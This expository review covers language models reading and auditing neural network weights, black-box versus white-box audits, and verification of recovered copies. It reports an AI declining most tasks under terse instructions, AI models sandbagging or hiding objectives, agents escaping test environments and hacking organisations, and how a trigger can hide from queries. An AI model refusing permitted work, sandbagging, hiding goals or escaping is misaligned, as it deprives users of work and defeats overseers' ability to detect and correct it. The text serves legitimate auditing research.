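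Ahmed found the same split between structure and meaning in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. In one test, some of the printed numbers were running averages that keep 90% of their old value at each training step. Opus 5.5 correctly inferred from values near 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that training had stopped after about three steps. In another, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network that sorts photographs into four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Opus correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs, but it named the outputs in the dataset's usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It also described an almost perfect classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, but the errors all suggest that Opus filled in the meaning from familiar datasets.

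### What successful edits show about understanding

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra improve a language model by editing its weights. Astra traced the model's repetitive output to one internal direction and removed it, and the model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. When Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the same task, it changed only the last stage of the model, leaving that direction intact, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Rescaling the final normalisation layer, which makes the choice of each token more random, alone raised the score to about 21%. Because two quite different edits can fix the same fault, a successful fix doesn't show that the editor has correctly explained the cause.

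Networks written by language models are much easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a network with 20,486 weights to play Breakout, and only 815 of them are nonzero. Without running this network, Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it into a short Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that Goworek and colleagues tested. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly all its weights, and nobody has shown that language models can translate one so completely.

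*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, fixing, writing and compressing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working ones, but they could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Reading numbers or running code

The critic Matthew Honnibal objected that Takehi and colleagues had grouped two different abilities together. Astra had only the printed numbers in the game and shape tests, but it could also write and run Python in the language model tests. A model that can run code can do arithmetic on millions of weights, which is closer to ordinary research than to reading.

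Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained tanh networks to predict who would die within a month. Each patient had ten medical characteristics and, in most of the networks, ten laboratory values with no medical meaning, so Astra couldn't guess their effects from what it knew about medicine. The researchers then planted one of two relationships in the data:

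- Threshold: each unit of one laboratory value above 6 adds 0.9 to the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the odds).
- Interaction: two other laboratory values together add about 1.6 to the log-odds if both are high, and almost nothing if only one is.

Some networks had a half-strength version of the planted relationship, and others had none. Astra had to write a simple formula that imitated the network. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as found if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. For example, if raising a value from 1 to 5 has no effect on the network's output but raising it from 5 to 9 adds 2.7, then in the formula the second step has to add at least 1.35 more than the first.

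Astra worked under three conditions. In the first, it had the printed weights and no tools. In the second, it had a calculator that could run code on the weights and also return the network's prediction for any patient. In the third, the calculator returned only predictions. This is how often it found the planted relationship:

| Weights in the network | Printed weights, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
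|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, the answers for 3,457 weights also varied widely. In three runs on the same network, Astra's estimates of the interaction's strength ranged from zero to 2.4 times its true size. In the runs that failed, Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the network's slopes for one average patient and assumed they held for every patient. The slopes were correct for that patient, but a formula with the same slopes for all patients can't contain a threshold or an interaction.

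With the calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs. It also never reported a strong effect at the planted locations in the 21 runs on networks that had no strong effect there. Three other GPT models were about as accurate when they had both the calculator and the weights.

Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. The strengths in Astra's formulas were between 0.97 and 1.10 times the true ones when it had only predictions, and between 0.85 and 1.11 times when it also had the weights. This makes sense for a smooth function of 20 inputs, because a program can vary one or two inputs at a time and observe how the prediction changes. Working from predictions alone would be much harder for a network that takes images or long texts as input, because no one can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs.

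### The same function with different weights

Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra's reading depended on the particular numbers it saw. They took two networks with 105 weights, reordered the hidden neurons and flipped the signs of half of them. These changes don't affect a tanh network's function, unlike shuffling numbers within a matrix, as in the game tests.

Astra's explanations stayed nearly the same. In Astra's formula for the first network, the planted relationship had a strength of 2.35 before the change and 2.44 afterwards. For the second network, the strength was 1.72 before and 1.71 afterwards. Liu and Yang conclude that Astra's explanations reflect the function a network computes rather than the pattern of numbers in its weights.

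The test rules out that Astra recognised a familiar list of weights or relied on each neuron's position in it. But the rearranged networks had the same neurons, apart from their order and signs, so Astra could have reasoned about individual neurons in both cases. A harder test would use a network that computes the same function with different neurons, such as one with extra neurons that cancel each other out. If Astra gave the same explanation for that network, it would be describing only the function.

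Astra could find an explanation of that kind, such as "risk rises once this value passes 6", from predictions alone, without the original weights. These tests didn't score answers about which neurons produce the threshold.

### Finding a biased subgroup

Hospitals often receive a prediction model without its training data, so Liu and Yang also tried a more realistic audit. They trained a network with 209 weights on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.6 too low, so it underestimated their odds of dying by a factor of about five.

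Astra had to find any group whose predicted risk didn't fit its other characteristics. With the calculator, it found the right group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only predictions, and identified the group's boundaries almost exactly. On a similar network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in six runs, in a run with the weights. A short search program without a language model found the group in under a second from predictions alone, although it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that program knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search.

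Without tools, how often Astra declined a task depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Given only a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. It then found the biased group in two of three audits, again with the age limit at 70. A refusal under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence that a model can't read a network.

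Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did worst at it. When asked to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 without changing anyone else's, it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds in all three runs. This minimizes the largest error for any one patient, but it is useless as a repair. With the calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but changed other patients' by 0.2 on average, which was slightly worse than a simple script did.

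Astra's descriptions also included effects that the networks had learned by accident. Networks trained on data with a threshold planted in one laboratory value had learned weak interactions between that value and others, although the simulated data had none. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients all learned these interactions. Someone could therefore explain these networks correctly and still draw a false conclusion about patients.

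### Clinical networks with a broken rule

A second clinical study seems at first to favour reading weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small ReLU networks to screen radiotherapy requests. A network should send a request to a specialist if it breaks any of four written rules, and otherwise pass it to an automated planner. The main networks had 433 weights, and 18 of them had a planted flaw:

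- Twelve ignored one rule, because in their training data that rule never applied without another one.
- Three applied a dose limit that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose.
- Three had a hidden trigger: they passed requests they should have stopped if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Opus 5.5 had the rules and the printed weights but no tools. It identified the flaw in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted limit, but in only one of the three with a trigger. It repaired all 16 networks whose flaw it had found, usually by changing about three weights.

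Opus used a sound method for the shifted limits, calculating where individual neurons switch on. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.2 per gray on the shortfall from a dose goal and a bias of −0.5. It switches on when the shortfall reaches 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 gray, but under the rule it should switch on at about zero. An ignored rule is just as easy to see, because the weights from its inputs are unusually small. Simple statistics designed for each kind of flaw also found all 15.

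Opus had more trouble with networks without flaws. It cleared two of five without prompting. Of the other three, it tentatively cleared one when the researchers forced it to answer, wrongly found a flaw in another, and never reached a verdict on the last. One suspicious neuron can reveal a flaw, but Opus would have to check how all the neurons work together to rule flaws out.

Nusrat and Nusrat also tried a black-box version, in which Opus could test a network on up to 150 requests but had no weights and no calculator. For each kind of flaw, this version did about as well as reading the weights. It found all five ignored rules and shifted limits, and one of three triggers. Liu and Yang describe it as doing worse, and its total was lower, with flaws found in 6 of 8 networks compared with 16 of 18. But three of its eight networks had triggers, a much larger share than among the 18. The black-box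 version was faster, taking two to three minutes per network.

Reading the weights gave more exact descriptions of when a network fails than black-box tests did. Further testing fully confirmed 32 of the 38 claims that came from reading weights, but only 5 of the 11 from black-box tests. The advantage is small here because the four rules are easy to write as code. A program that compared all 21 main networks with the rules separated every flawed network from every healthy one in 0.4 seconds.

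### Why the two clinical studies differ

The tests differed most in how much calculation the black-box version allowed. Opus had to choose 150 requests and interpret the results without running code, while Astra could run thousands of predictions through a program and fit formulas to them. With that much data, Astra could locate a boundary as precisely as from the weights.

The networks also differed. Opus could repair networks with 4,801 weights without tools, while Astra became unreliable at 3,457. Those larger networks all failed to apply the same rule, and this was visible in the small weights on the rule's inputs. In a tanh network, every neuron responds at least slightly to every patient, so a planted relationship depends on many neurons together, and finding it takes far more arithmetic. Opus also had the exact rules that its networks should follow, whereas Astra had to describe a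 whole function or decide what counted as unusual. The two studies also used different language models, so none of these explanations is certain.

Weights ought to help most with finding triggers, because a tester is unlikely to hit on the right input by chance. The volume to be treated could be anything from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, and only about one in 80 randomly chosen volumes would fall in the trigger's range. Liu and Yang planted nothing so narrow, so their result doesn't show that predictions are enough to find a trigger. But Opus did no better at finding the trigger with the weights than without them.

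### A model trained to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read other networks. Those networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the weights that turn tokens into vectors.

The researchers first taught the language model to calculate a transformer's output from that transformer's weights. When it had to work through a whole neuron layer in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring that layer's weights. The researchers then had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left everything else to ordinary code, and its accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. As with Astra, the difficulty was in carrying out a long calculation rather than in reading the numbers.

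They then trained a version to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular token sets off. Its training data contained no backdoors, only harmless oddities such as unusually large weights or neurons that never switch on. It scored 0.93 on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.81 on a mixture that included faint and deliberately disguised backdoors. Hand-built statistics did about as well on the kinds of backdoor they suited but were close to chance on others.

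This is better evidence for reading weights than the trigger results of Nusrat and Nusrat, but the detector isn't ready for practical use. At the setting where it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean transformers. If one transformer in 100 had a backdoor, about 95% of the transformers it flagged would be clean. The detector also only warns that a backdoor may be present. Kabra and colleagues think that it picks up statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors and doesn't find the backdoor's mechanism. Its overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when it started from the version that could calculate outputs, so learning to run a network didn't help it detect backdoors.

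### How far these results reach

Most of these tests had few runs. Liu and Yang ran most combinations of network and condition three times, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. Their total of 39 out of 39 is much stronger evidence, with a lower limit of 91%, but it covers only two kinds of relationship, both with a simple form that the researchers chose. Nusrat and Nusrat planted one flaw in each network, and Opus missed a second flaw that had arisen by accident in all four of their pilot networks. Real networks may have many flaws, of kinds that researchers have not thought to plant in a test.

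Network size is the other limit. Kundu needed at least 2.6 tokens to print each weight for Opus 5.5. At that rate, the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts would take about 175 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Files and search tools let a model read selectively, but models have learned little that way so far. In ten out of ten attempts, Astra picked out a language model with 190 million weights that Goworek and colleagues had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or worked out its effect.

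## Audits compared with and without access to internals

Most of the networks in those tests were small, and researchers had usually planted the fault themselves. Auditors of commercial language models look for unknown problems in networks with billions of weights, and often can only send queries. If seeing the internals made their audits much more successful, outsiders would have a strong reason to recover weights that a developer won't share.

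### What weights add to queries

Someone with a model's weights can run the model themselves and read its activations on any input. They can also switch off or change one part of it to test a claim about what that part does.

Weights also let auditors calculate gradients with little compute. Suppose an auditor wants to know which small change to an image would most affect a digit classifier's output. With queries alone, they could change each of the 784 pixels in turn, which takes 785 queries including one for the original image. With the weights, a single backward pass gives the output's slope with respect to all 784 pixels. Auditors can follow these slopes to find inputs that make a model fail.

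The other main use is fine-tuning, or training the model a little more. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but training on a few new examples can bring those abilities back, so fine-tuning can show whether an ability is still there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on one correct answer restored the full performance of models that deliberately did badly on tests, although it didn't reliably identify those models.

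### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because no one can try every input. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees a harmless answer can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter that blocked a harmful one.

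One example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with access to its activations can also check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no probe can find this information, that is better evidence than the answers alone that the model won't use it, although the probes may be too weak. If a probe finds it, the auditor still has to show that the model uses it.

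Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the results of internal tests. Recovering the weights would provide none of these.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. This access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results show how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum may not be enough for every audit.

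Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private information. In 2021, Google also told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work.

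Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do. But they warn that some internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs and no bias, and an auditor can see both inputs and their weighted sum. If inputs of (1, 1) give a sum of 5 and inputs of (1, 2) give 7, the weights must be 3 and 2. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs and a bias, the auditor would need only 4,097 suitable observations.

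### Looking for behaviour that a model hides

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

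This comparison is often cited as evidence for white-box access, but it can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because each team had either both or neither. The training data may well have mattered more. The model had learned partly from documents that described the behaviour, and a text search could find them. An outsider who recovered the weights would not have those documents.

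*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools more systematically. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

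The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
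| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools read or changed activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses almost cancel out.

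The white-box tools did sometimes provide useful evidence. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. It succeeded in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

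In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but didn't use it. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help to use a tool well.

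*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that reading a model's activations helped an auditor guess its secrets, but that making the model begin its reply with words like "My secret is" worked better. One of the models gave advice that assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender.

Black-box access here includes more than many services allow their customers, such as writing the start of the model's reply or removing the chat format. Someone who had the weights could do both, so weights could help even an auditor who never looked at the model's activations.

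### When queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each of model access, data and computation contributes to an audit. They trained a small network to act as the auditor for each combination of the three. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs to see enough outputs.

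In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the prediction scored 0.50, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it contains the most information about which input the classifier actually received.

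An auditor with the weights wouldn't need these clues, because they could run the query themselves and compare the result with the developer's answer. Recovered weights would help only if the developer had answered honestly during the recovery. Otherwise, the auditor might have an accurate copy of the function that produced the false answers instead of the model's own.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had to say whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Without access to the hidden layers, detection scored 0.90 on average using 3,000 example conversations. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 using 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Deeper access added little for most of the models.

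The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With all the data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model gives a different answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, more access made the detectors worse. They may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself.

These results support access to internals for some purposes, but they aren't direct evidence about weights. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* work on activations, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for future work. Liu and Yang's clinical tests are an exception, but in those tests the weights made no measurable difference to how well Astra described a network. Anyone with the weights can calculate the activations, so weights should be at least as useful as activations to a skilled auditor.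 How much more useful they are remains largely untested for language models.

### Whether a recovered copy could replace granted access

How useful a copy would be depends on whether it has the original weights or only the same function:

| Task | Copy with the same function | Copy with the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate how inputs affect outputs | Works | Works |
| Read the original's features | May miss auxiliary features | Works after matching the neurons |
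| Switch off parts of the original | The parts may differ | Works after matching the neurons |
| Fine-tune to look for suppressed abilities | May give a different result | Works, but scaling can matter |

The slopes depend only on the function, so any functionally equivalent copy gives the right ones. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers already use public models to design harmful inputs, then try them on private models. An accurate copy of the private model would make this method much more reliable, for auditors as well as attackers.

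Fine-tuning is less predictable. Suppose a network computes y = a·max(0, bx). The weights a = 1 and b = 1 give the same function as a = 0.1 and b = 10. For a positive x, a small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, so the same step has about 50 times as much effect on the second. An auditor who measures how quickly a harmful ability returns during fine-tuning could therefore get a misleading answer from a rescaled copy.

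A lie detector trained on the original network's activations could fail on a functionally equivalent copy for a different reason. The detector might rely on an auxiliary feature, such as a pair of neurons that cancel each other out but still respond to signs of lying. The copy would have the original's essential features but might lack this one.

This is an inference from the theorem about networks with one hidden layer, and no one has tested it on a recovered language model. The problem may be small. A feature that causes the model to lie affects its output, so it can't be auxiliary. Goyal and colleagues also got most of their improvement from a layer close to the output, and Lee and Kondor's theorem implies that functionally equivalent models often have closely related final states. An auditor could then train a new detector on the copy.

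The same theorem suggests that some of this improvement may not require weights. Goyal and colleagues' detectors without access to hidden layers received only the text and an eight-number summary of the log-probabilities. Under Lee and Kondor's conditions, a complete list of scores contains everything in the final hidden state, so a service that returned complete scores might support much better lie detection than these detectors did.

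Nobody can yet recover a language model as large as those in *AuditBench*, which have about 44,000 times as many weights as the largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered. An outsider could train a rough imitation, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that findings from a substitute model deserve little confidence, and that investigators have no agreed way to express the uncertainty. If the developer has updated the original since an incident, an outsider would also need proof of which version caused the harm, and most services don't provide any.

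### What regulators can demand

A regulator may be able to get the weights by asking for them. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, or to investigate serious risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model.

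*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, specifies what that access may include. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. It can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep what they learn confidential.

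For almost every kind of audit, giving evaluators the weights directly is much better than having them recover the weights. The evaluators would get the exact weights, including any auxiliary features, without making millions of queries. They could also separate the model from its filters, whereas a copy made from a service's answers would imitate both together.

The powers are new, though, and their limits are in dispute. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once such a model escapes and affects the EU market. On 4 December, Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes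 Over AI Agent Escapes*, reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings but said it had so far only sent requests for information. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales.

Voluntary access can be much narrower. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, and that OpenAI removed non-public information from their report.

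Article 92 gives no access to journalists, academics or companies that buy a model, so they might still want to recover weights. The article also covers only general-purpose models, while recovery has so far worked on small networks that do one task. A hospital that wants to check a supplier's small risk classifier may therefore have more use for recovery than a regulator investigating a commercial language model.

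## What can be verified from recovered weights

A hospital that buys a risk classifier might want to check whether the supplier is still running the version the hospital tested, whether the classifier has a stated property (for example, that predicted risk never falls as age rises), or whether it behaves very differently on a few rare patients. The hospital can check the version without recovering any weights. A recovered copy is more useful for proving a stated property, but it is a poor way to rule out rare behaviour, because the queries used to produce the copy may have missed it.

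### Which model a service is running

Companies that host public language models sometimes alter them, for example by rounding the weights to save money, and don't always tell their customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for such changes by comparing text from a hosted service with text generated from the published weights.

Suppose the published model completes a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Two completions from the same source match in two of three positions, but a pair with one from each source matches in 0.5 positions on average. The test adds the two same-source averages and subtracts twice the mixed average, which gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If both sources were the same model, the result would usually be close to zero. The researchers repeat the calculation many times on samples that all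 come from the published model to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

With 25 prompts and about ten completions for each, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It always detected when one model replaced another, except for some pairs within the Llama family. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that ranks one completion from a service against about 100 from a local copy. If the service runs the same model as the local copy, every rank should be equally likely.

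When a service's outputs pass a test against a published model, an auditor can study the published weights instead of recovering them, although the service could still behave differently on prompts outside the test. For a private model, customers can only compare the service's outputs with its earlier ones, unless the developer supplies samples.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes a way to check whether a single list of scores came from a particular model. Most language models rescale their final hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so someone who knows that layer can undo it and check whether the result has the right length. Suppose the fixed length is 1, and the last layer doubles the first number and triples the second. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) then produces scores of (1.2, 2.4), and undoing the layer gives back a vector of length 1.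 Scores of (1.2, 2) would give (0.6, 0.67), which has a length of about 0.9, so they can't have come from this model.

In tests on public models, this check always identified the right one and even distinguished Olmo 2 from a version saved slightly earlier in training. A developer could give the last layer's weights to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether the model had produced a harmful output. Faking a match without those weights seems impractical for large models. Collecting enough outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost about $150,000, and the calculation for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years with known methods.

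However, the check requires scores, which few services provide. It also covers only the last layer, so a developer who retrained only the earlier layers would still pass.

### Proving a property

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in some region. These proofs require the network's weights, but unlike the proofs that Wu and colleagues used to judge explanations, they don't require anyone to understand the network.

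For example, suppose the network that computes the distance between two numbers is given an x₁ between 4 and 5 and an x₂ between 1 and 2. Then x₁ − x₂ is between 2 and 4, so for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off, and the output is between 2 and 4.

The method gets harder when a neuron could be either on or off. If x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 1 and 2, neuron 1 gives at most 1 and neuron 2 gives at most 2, so the output is at most 3. But the true maximum is 2, because the two neurons can't both be on. A verification program can find this maximum by checking x₁ > x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately. With 30 neurons that could be either on or off, there could be more than a billion cases to check. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) cites a proof that problems of this kind are NP-complete for ReLU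 networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems on networks with from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered has about 1.6 million weights, well within that range.

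The size of the region is often a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Most of the problems cover small changes to a particular input, such as slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of one photograph, and even these can be too hard. One team tried 60,000 such problems on six image classifiers, all trained to make robustness easier to prove. After 1,000 seconds on each problem, the most successful program had failed to settle 5% of the problems overall and 14% of those for one classifier.

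Some problems cover a network's whole operating range, but those networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 weights. It might therefore be possible to verify a hospital's small risk classifier this way, but a commercial language model is far too large. The competition's sentence classifier also has about 4,000 weights, but the proofs don't cover the much larger language model that produces its inputs.

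The proofs also have practical weaknesses. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin could fail when the network runs. Verification programs can contain bugs too. The one that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### From the copy to the original

If a copy is functionally equivalent to the original, every proof about the copy's outputs also applies to the original. Real copies contain small errors, so an auditor has to allow for them.

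Suppose each of the copy's outputs is within e of the original's on every input in a region, and an auditor proves that the copy scores "high risk" at least m above "low risk" throughout that region. The original's high-risk score could be lower than the copy's by up to e, and its low-risk score higher by up to e, so its lead is at least m − 2e. With m = 3 and e = 0.5, the lead is at least 2. With m = 3 and e of 1.5 or more, the proof no longer guarantees that the original scores "high risk" above "low risk".

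Very small errors in the weights can make e large. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, 128 ReLU neurons, and output weights of 0.2 or −0.2. Each recovered input weight is off by up to 0.00005, and everything else is exact.

- The total input to a neuron is off by at most 784 × 0.00005 = 0.0392.
- ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's contribution to an output is off by at most 0.2 × 0.0392 = 0.00784.
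- Together, the 128 neurons can change an output by at most 128 × 0.00784, or about 1.

The auditor would therefore have to prove a margin of more than 2 for the copy to learn anything about the original.

This is the worst case, in which all the errors change the output in the same direction. If their signs were random, the output would typically be off by about 0.003, even with every pixel at 1. The average error also tends to be much smaller than the largest. When Goldfeder and colleagues recovered a network of this shape with 3.3 million queries, the largest error in any weight was 0.000045, but the average error in the input weights was 0.0000025. If the errors in the example had that average, they could change an output by at most about 0.05.

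An outsider can't measure these errors without the original weights. Agreement between independently trained students suggests the errors are small, but it doesn't give a proven limit to use as e.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove directly that two networks' outputs stay within e of each other. The program tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer, which is often much faster than analysing each one separately. It suits a developer who has removed some of a network's weights and wants to show that the smaller version still behaves the same way. But it needs the weights of both networks, so an auditor could use it to check a recovered copy only if they already had the original's weights, in which case they wouldn't need the copy.

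An outsider can compare the copy's outputs with the original's on new random inputs. If they agree to within e on 3 million of them, the outsider can be 95% confident that they differ by more than e on at most about one in a million such inputs. A property proved for the copy with a margin above 2e would then hold for the original on all but about one in a million such inputs. This check is useful against common errors, but it can miss rare ones.

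### Rare triggers

Suppose a network misbehaves on one in a billion random inputs. If an auditor tries 3.3 million random inputs, the chance that none of them triggers the misbehavior is 0.999999999^3,300,000, or about 99.7%. The auditor would need about 3 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how the network implements the trigger. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₂ − 11), where the inputs are twelve pixels with values normally between 0 and 1. Only about one random image in 479 million activates it. But if the service accepts any number as a pixel value, setting one pixel above 11 and the others to 0 also activates it. The geometric method, which looks for bends along long lines, would probably find this neuron quickly.

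A second-layer neuron can be much better hidden. Here is one for a network with three inputs between 0 and 1:

z = max(0, 1 − 1100 × (|x₁ − 0.3| + |x₂ − 0.6| + |x₃ − 0.2|))

Two first-layer neurons can compute each distance, as in the toy network. Neuron z is on for about one input in a billion. If those six first-layer neurons connect only to z, their bends don't affect the output wherever z is off, so no query there provides any evidence of the trigger.

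The committee of students doesn't solve this problem, because nothing makes the students likely to disagree about the trigger if no query has hit it. The students might end up with different weights for the neurons that should form the trigger. An auditor could then tell that something was undetermined, but not what it did. Goldfeder and colleagues also found that adapting the queries isn't enough in itself. When they generated new queries similar to those on which the copy did worst, the largest weight error was still more than 3, as it was with random queries.

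The geometric method also can't reach some weights, and these can matter on common inputs as well as rare ones. In the smaller digit classifier that Liu and colleagues recovered, one unreachable weight was in use on 11% of inputs. The copy would lack any trigger that depended on such a weight.

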